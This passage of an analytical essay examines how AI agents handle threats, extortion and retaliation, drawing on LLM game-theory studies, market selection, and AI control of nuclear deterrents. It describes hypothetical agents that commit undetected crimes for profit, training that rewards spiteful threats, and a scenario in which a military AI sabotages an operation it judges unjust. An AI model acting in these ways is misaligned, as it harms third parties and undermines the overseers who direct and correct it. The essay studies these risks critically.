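Repeated games offer far more data, though the settings are more artificial. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly among hostile opponents.

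That description of the companies soon went out of date. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over a few generations, OpenAI's smallest models had gone from cooperating half the time to almost never, while Google's had moved the other way. GPT-5.4, a larger model, cooperated 48% of the time. A firm that relies on its agent's default behavior instead of giving it a rule could find that a routine upgrade has made an overly compliant agent aggressive, or the reverse.

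The models also differed in the tenth and last round, after which no one could be punished. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games through the ninth round but never in the tenth.

If an agent that always cooperates meets one that cooperates nine times and then defects, the usual payoffs give the cooperator 27 points and the defector 32. The cooperator would have scored 28 if it had also defected in the last round, so it loses one point by trusting the other side to the end. Two agents that defect from the start score 10 points each. In a short game against an opponent that mostly cooperates, an agent loses far more points by being too suspicious than by being too trusting.

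Extortionate opponents are a harder test. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in which biology students played against extortionate and generous programs, but replaced the students with language models. Each model played each program 50 times, for 30 rounds each time. Models trained mainly to follow instructions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, were often reluctant to retaliate, which Jung and colleagues call passive compliance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to go for the immediate payoff, which undermined cooperation even with generous programs. A brief reminder to maximize their total over all rounds made several of these reasoning models play more like tit-for-tat.

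Passive compliance was the profitable choice here, as it would have been for the students, because the programs couldn't learn from resistance. The models were small and open-weight, with around 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the models that companies would trust with a negotiation.

One small test shows an agent doing roughly what the theory of generous strategies recommends. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two sellers each choose how much to produce, and producing more lowers the other's profit. The researchers made one seller raise its output from the cooperative level of 3.75 to 5.625. The other agent answered with 5, slightly more than would have maximized its own profit. By the paper's profit formula, the extra output lowered its profit by about 0.1 and the betrayer's by about 1.8, if the same formula applies to both. When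 the betrayer cut back to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75 at once.

### Why these losses are hard to separate

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the only way to resist an extortioner and also the only way to punish one. A model that keeps cooperating is both yielding and failing to retaliate, so its score can't show which of the two loses it points.

Each of the other experiments leaves something out. None of Payne's models ever conceded anything, so his games reveal a lot about failing to retaliate but nothing about how conceding would have affected the outcome. The scheduling agents could concede or hold out, but the scores don't cover the target's side. The agents that fought over the shared program made no demands of each other at first, so there was nothing to yield to. In the vending simulations, an agent's balance also depends on how well it buys stock and sets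 prices.

Jung and colleagues come closest to testing a rule against retaliation. In simulated societies of five agents, they instructed some to remain cooperative and resist the urge to retaliate. But the other agents were copies of the same model without those instructions, so the study didn't test the rule against extortioners or thieves, the opponents most likely to exploit it.

A cleaner experiment would give copies of one model the four combinations of rules in the table of Bobs, which are yielding or never yielding, with or without retaliation. Each copy would then face an extortionist, a thief and an undeterred threatener. The extortionist would have to read the copy's rule before deciding whether to make a threat. Otherwise, the results would show only the drawbacks of never yielding. The surrogate-goal experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues had no threatener that made this choice,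 and the coercive agents in the scheduling experiment were instructed to coerce whoever they met.

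## Which rule would survive competition in markets and in war?

An experiment like that would measure how much an agent loses by following each rule, but a rule can survive even if agents lose money by following it for years. Its survival also depends on whether the people using the agent notice the loss, whether something else can do the work that the agent gives up by following the rule, and whether the loss changes once rivals follow the same rule.

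### Does competition favor ruthless agents?

AI agents can evolve without genes, because their designs differ, some do better than others, and the successful ones can be copied. Suppose that two vendors sell purchasing agents. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent never to get caught breaking it. The two agents behave alike almost all the time, but occasionally the second finds a profitable crime that nobody will detect. Its customers earn slightly more, so other firms switch to that agent, and the first vendor loosens its own agent's instructions to win them back, although nobody wanted a criminal agent. Pessimists conclude that competition will favor agents that deceive and grab what they can, because such agents have more options than scrupulous ones.

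This argument seems to count against all three rules because each removes options, but it assumes that an extra option can't hurt. Being able to give in to threats can hurt, because a target who might pay attracts extortionists who would leave alone a target known never to yield. The argument is therefore strongest where other agents can't see which rule an agent follows.

Competition also takes time to eliminate a rule. If the number of agents with a rule shrinks by 1% relative to their rivals with each new generation of models, it halves in about 69 generations, or more than 11 years at six generations a year. If it shrinks by 20%, it halves in about six months. A rule that is only a small disadvantage could last a long time, even if the pessimists are right that competition works against it.

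Developers also select agents during training, before any customer sees them. Macé and colleagues describe several ways this could produce spite. If opponents give in to a spiteful agent because they expect it to fight, training rewards the spite. An agent that learns by imitating people may also pick up their habit of taking revenge even when they gain nothing from it.

Scoring agents on their rank can also make their threats credible. Switching off the data feed costs Boyle $1 million and Arden $2 million. A developer who scored agents on profit would penalize Boyle's agent for doing this unprovoked, but a developer who had the two firms compete and kept the agent that finished ahead would reward it. Arden's worthless lawsuit would produce an even larger lead, since it costs Arden $500,000 and Boyle $10 million. An agent that had learned to care only about its lead would be glad to file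 the suit, so others would believe its threat even without a reputation or a commitment.

Training can also fail to remove harsh behavior that never occurs during training. An agent might cooperate until somebody defects and then punish them forever. If every agent in training cooperates, the punishment never happens, so it never hurts the agent's results. It appears only after release, perhaps in response to an accident.

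Macé and colleagues suggest remedies that include scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank, removing games like Chicken from the training mix, and filtering the data that agents learn to imitate. Some of these may take little effort. As they acknowledge, it is harder to distinguish spite from justified punishment and to show that the less spiteful agent can still compete.

### Who decides which agents survive?

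Selection also shaped dogs, but breeders decided what counted as success, and they can keep producing lapdogs that would starve in the wild. AI developers likewise choose which traits to train and which versions to discard. This is a good reply to the claim that ruthless agents will win regardless of what people want, but it is weaker if some people want ruthless agents. Breeders also produced fighting dogs, and a firm may not mind if the agent it buys to deal with its suppliers treats them ruthlessly.

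MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, consider the broader objection that competition will erase any character a developer gives an AI. They accept that competition limits developers' choices considerably, and that users can often override an AI's character by rewriting its instructions or training it further. But they think developers still have a real choice. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ meaningfully. There will probably be only a handful of leading companies, and AI may develop too fast for the market to eliminate traits that make a small or moderate difference to profits. Early choices may also last because they shape what the public expects and what regulators require.

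They also argue that market pressure won't directly shape how an AI behaves in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, because few customers will choose an AI for how it handles one. Threats and thefts differ from constitutional crises because they become more common when a firm's purchasing agent handles them badly. Once thieves learn that a popular agent never retaliates, they will look for its users. Rarity therefore protects a never-yield rule from market pressure better than it protects a never-retaliate rule, because never yielding makes threats rarer.

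Customers can also select only on what they notice, and much of what each rule does is invisible to them.

| Rule | What the user sees | What the user doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| No-extortion | Rivals that profit from threats | Lawsuits and reprisals that the firm avoided |
| Never-retaliate | Thefts that went unanswered | Worse terms from others who know the rule; feuds that never started |
| Never-yield | Losses that followed a refusal | Threats that nobody made |

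This affects the rule of never yielding most. When a refusal ends badly, the user knows the date and the amount lost, as did the executives who compared the two casino companies, but has no record of the threats that the rule prevented. Users are therefore likely to abandon the rule too soon, even where it saves them money. They may keep the rule of never retaliating too long, because if its main cost is slightly worse prices, a firm could pay them for years without knowing why.

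### A supplier threatens to withhold the goods

Suppose Boyle's agent faces an ordinary commercial threat. It has ordered $100,000 worth of scanners that Boyle needs for a customer's warehouse by Friday. On Wednesday, the supplier's agent says it won't ship them unless Boyle pays another $20,000. Without the scanners, Boyle will lose $70,000 in penalties and replacement costs. The supplier can sell them to somebody else, but for $15,000 less than the original price.

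A signed contract settles much of the argument about baselines that made the data feed case difficult. Boyle is entitled to the scanners at $100,000. Withholding them would leave Boyle worse off than it should be and would lose the supplier money, so the demand is extortion. A no-extortion rule would have stopped the supplier's agent from making it.

What Boyle's agent can do depends on its own rule:

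- **Never-yield.** It refuses. On these figures, that is the better choice for this order alone if the chance that the supplier will withhold the scanners is below 2 in 7.
- **Never-retaliate.** It can pay or refuse. In either case it can claim compensation in court and buy its next scanners elsewhere. But if the supplier's own warehouse runs on Boyle's software, the agent can't lock the supplier out in revenge.
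- **No-extortion.** It has the same choices, and it can also warn the supplier that withholding the scanners will end its access to the software, and follow through. Suppose that this would cost the supplier $30,000 and Boyle $10,000.

With no court and no retaliation, the threat is profitable for the supplier if Boyle's chance of paying is above 15/35, or 43%. If Boyle is certain to lock the supplier out after refusing to pay, the threshold rises to 45/65, or 69%.

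Now suppose Boyle doesn't retaliate but can sue, and a court makes the supplier cover Boyle's losses half the time. If Boyle refuses and the supplier withholds the scanners, the supplier loses $15,000 on the resale and pays an average of $35,000 in compensation. If Boyle pays, it can sue to get the $20,000 back, so the supplier keeps $10,000 on average. The threshold is now 50/60, or 83%. Leaving aside legal fees, a court that works half the time protects Boyle better than certain retaliation does, partly because the court can also take back the money from a successful threat, whereas Boyle's lockout applies only when a threat fails.

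Boyle can protect itself by changing suppliers after a threat, even if it always pays what the threat demands. Suppose the supplier earns $30,000 a year from Boyle's orders, and Boyle changes suppliers after any threat, whether or not it paid. The supplier gains $20,000 from the threat and loses $30,000 in orders, so the threat is a mistake even if Boyle is certain to give in. Punishing Alice for her threat cost Bob $1,000 on top of the $1,000 he had paid, but changing suppliers may cost Boyle very little. A sensibly worded never-retaliate rule allows it, because the supplier had no right to next year's orders. If other buyers hear about the threat and leave too, the supplier loses even more.

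A New York court decided a similar case in 1971, *Austin Instrument v. Loral*. Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy and had ordered parts from Austin. Austin threatened to stop deliveries unless Loral paid higher prices and gave it another order. Loral couldn't find another manufacturer that would deliver in time, so it agreed, waited until it had the parts, then demanded its money back. The court ruled that Loral had agreed under duress and could recover the increase. Loral yielded without retaliating and came out better than a never-yielding buyer that lost its Navy contract would have.

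This protection is limited when a buyer has only one possible supplier and can't leave, or when a supplier is about to close and doesn't care about next year's orders. Lawsuits are also too expensive for small sums. If the supplier had asked for $1,000, suing would have cost Boyle more than it could recover, and changing suppliers might have too.

A never-yield rule is useful for these small demands. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that the supplier would withhold the scanners over $1,000. Refusing costs Boyle $1,400 on average and paying costs $1,000, so a manager considering only this order would pay. But if paying leads to even one more demand of the same size, refusing is cheaper. Managers also pay small sums to avoid an afternoon of arguing, while an AI agent can argue all afternoon for very little money. Firms might therefore choose an agent that refuses small demands even if they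 have no theory of deterrence.

### What replaces retaliation between states?

States have few of these substitutes. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto action against themselves, so no court can force them to pay compensation. A state can't move away from its neighbors, and it may disagree with them about the baseline, such as where the border runs. It can build defenses and find allies, but allies deter attackers largely because they might fight back.

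A country that can't safely give up retaliation can still use AI agents that never retaliate. AIs could manage supplies, analyze intelligence and shoot down incoming missiles, while people alone decided whether to strike back. The rule would have to count shooting down a missile as defense rather than retaliation. The alternative is to give an AI control of the deterrent and let it strike without asking anyone.

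If people keep the decision to retaliate, the country can still deter an attack, provided that enough of its leaders and weapons would survive one. A country with missile submarines at sea, for example, can wait until the next day to retaliate. Speed matters more in exchanges between machines, such as cyberattacks, where an AI that waits for permission may lose the systems it is protecting before anyone reads its request. Commanders would see that loss, so armed forces would probably drop the rule against retaliating in those exchanges first.

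An argument for letting an AI control the deterrent is that others may find its threats easier to believe. A leader whose country is already doomed has little reason to retaliate, and an attacker knows this. A computer weighs the consequences only if somebody has programmed it to. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible. The study gave 800 British people a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to launch a nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its troops. Some participants read that President Putin would make the final decision, and others read that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically.

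Participants who read about the automated system rated the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20% compared with 10.9%). But between 42% and 47% of participants supported crossing it, depending on the version they read. Schwartz and Horowitz ran two more studies, one with 117 members of the British Parliament, and describe the evidence from all three as somewhat inconsistent.

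The experiment probably overstates what a real government would gain. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, but a real adversary might suspect a bluff. The fictional Russia used its threat to keep territory it had just seized, so automation helps an extortionist as well as a defender. A country that automated its deterrent would also give rivals a reason to automate threats against it.

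The greater danger is a mistaken launch. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch that hadn't happened. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and didn't pass the warning on. If an AI controlled the deterrent, no person would make that judgment. Suppose that a country has a 1 in 500 chance each year of suffering a nuclear attack, and that automating its response would halve this. Automation would then prevent one attack every thousand years on average. If a mistaken launch would be as disastrous as an attack, automation is worthwhile only if the machine averages fewer than one such mistake in a thousand years. These odds are invented, but the real ones would have to be about as favorable to justify automation.

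### Do states really tie their own hands?

*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) argues that states almost never make their commitments credible by making it hard for themselves to back down. A leader whose hands are tied may have to fight what Reiter calls the wrong war, and with nuclear weapons that war could do so much damage that leaders prefer to keep a way out, even if others find their promises less convincing. Schelling and others thought that states often tie their hands, as a driver does by throwing away the steering wheel. If that were right, military competition would favor agents that can't be talked out of a commitment, whether to refuse or to retaliate.

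He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language loose enough to let a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. He argues that when states post small numbers of troops abroad, they don't do it to force themselves into a war if those troops die. He treats President Lyndon Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged America to defend South Vietnam as an exception. To be more convincing, states prefer to spend money in advance, for example on weapons, because this shows resolve while leaving them free to back down.

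According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the usual counterexample, the Soviet system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, left the decision to launch to a person. Its sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they found one and the system could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. In a later chapter, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), Reiter concludes that no state has given a computer the power to go to war on its own, even with Perimeter.

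A government that refuses to bind itself in war is unlikely to let its software bind it. The record is therefore reassuring about AIs that hold the deterrent, but it suggests that never-yield rules have poor prospects in war. Reiter limits his claim to war, and elsewhere he expects people to tie their hands when credibility is worth more to them than flexibility. A firm can survive wrongly refusing a demand over a shipment of scanners, so binding rules have a better chance in commerce. The automatic tariffs that Slantchev mentions fit this pattern.

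Reiter's evidence also comes mostly from a period when computers could do much less. Some scholars have already proposed an American version of Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automated threats to alarm people into supporting higher military spending, a disadvantage for the country making the threats. Their first study found no significant effect, possibly because any nuclear threat had already alarmed the participants. A leader who compared the two arrangements on these results would see a gain in credibility and no obvious political drawback.

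In November 2024, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the White House announced that President Biden and President Xi had affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the official Chinese summary of their meeting was similar. Two years later, President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

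The agreement is known from Bessent's remarks, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in any military decision, and then that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The second version would let an AI retaliate on its own in small ways, for example by jamming a radar in response to a small attack. Under both versions, an officer could have ten seconds to approve whatever the machine recommends.

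The broader version is roughly that people decide whether to retaliate and AIs never do so on their own. It would be easier to sustain if both countries followed it, since neither would have to worry that the other's machines were faster. But neither can easily check that the other is following it, because an order to strike looks the same from outside whether a person or a program gave it.

MacAskill and Davidson suggest that advanced AI might give the leading country so much power that it could choose its military AI's character fairly freely and still keep a decisive advantage. Such a country could use an AI that never retaliates. MacAskill and Davidson also imagine a country six months behind that fears the leader's AI would depose its government, and therefore threatens to attack the leader's data centers. If the two countries had negotiated and verified rules for what their AIs would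 refuse to do, the weaker one would have less reason to make that threat. A no-extortion rule that others can verify would therefore benefit the stronger country too.

An AI that decided for itself when to refuse would probably not last. In another of their scenarios, a military AI decides that an operation is unjust and sabotages it, and the government replaces it with a competitor's model that follows orders. The AI that keeps its place has limits that both political parties helped write and that people tested in public beforehand. A ban on retaliation would be more likely to survive if it were set up that way than if commanders discovered it during a war.

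### What if rivals adopt the rule too?

If every agent followed a never-retaliate rule, nobody would carry out an extortionate threat, but the first agent to start stealing would face only locks and courts. In a market with good courts, that may be enough to deter theft. Between states, the reward for abandoning the rule grows as more of them adopt it, because there are more targets that won't retaliate.

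A no-extortion rule holds up better, because an agent that breaks it faces others that are free to retaliate. A firm loses nothing by giving up extortion if its targets never pay, but if most of them do, it gives up profits that its rivals make from threats. In war, the rule's weakness is that each government will call its own threats defensive, and there is no contract to settle which of them is right.

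The never-yield rule can lose followers once it has stopped the threats. Take the supplier that profits from threats only if the chance of payment is above 43%, and suppose that suppliers can't tell which rule a buyer follows. Once more than 57% of buyers never yield, suppliers stop making threats. The other buyers are then safe without the rule, and those who have it see no benefit. Some will drop it, perhaps without noticing, when they upgrade to a new model. When the share that would pay rises above 43%, the threats return. The market would probably settle near the point where threats become profitable, rather than at universal refusal.

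If suppliers can read a buyer's rule, they threaten only buyers who would give in. Users who drop the rule of never yielding soon start receiving demands, so they can see that the rule was protecting them. Never yielding is therefore much more likely to last where agents can prove which rule they follow.

If every agent refused to yield to threats, disputes could also go unsettled. Firms with this rule can still let a court settle a contract dispute. But if two states with this rule disagreed about a border, each would treat the other's claim as a threat, so neither could give way and only force would change the border. The models in Payne's simulated crises behaved much like these states.

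Most users would therefore want to be able to overrule the agent when a loss could ruin them. Suppose that failing to deliver the scanners would cost Boyle $20 million and bankrupt it. No sensible owner would accept a 1 in 50 chance of that to save $20,000. Boyle's chief executive would overrule the agent, pay, and sue afterwards.

Such an override gives threateners a reason to threaten ruinous harm, just as a $50 million exception invites a threat of $51 million. Courts make this less dangerous in markets. Alice's button cost her $500 to press however much harm it did, but the supplier's cost of carrying out its threat rises with the harm, because Boyle can sue for its losses. Even if Boyle had only a 50% chance of recovering half of the $20 million, the supplier would expect to lose $5 million by withholding the scanners. Courts don't deter threateners who are bankrupt or anonymous, so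 the override would remain a weakness against ransomware gangs.

Between states, larger threats are riskier to carry out mainly because the target can strike back. An AI negotiator that refuses small demands would be useful against a neighbor that asks for one village at a time, each too small to be worth a war. But if the negotiator passes nuclear threats to the president, who may give in, the neighbor has a reason to make its next threat nuclear. Letting the president yield is much safer if the neighbor also believes that the president might retaliate. If Reiter is right about leaders, they will insist on deciding for themselves both whether to yield and whether to retaliate.
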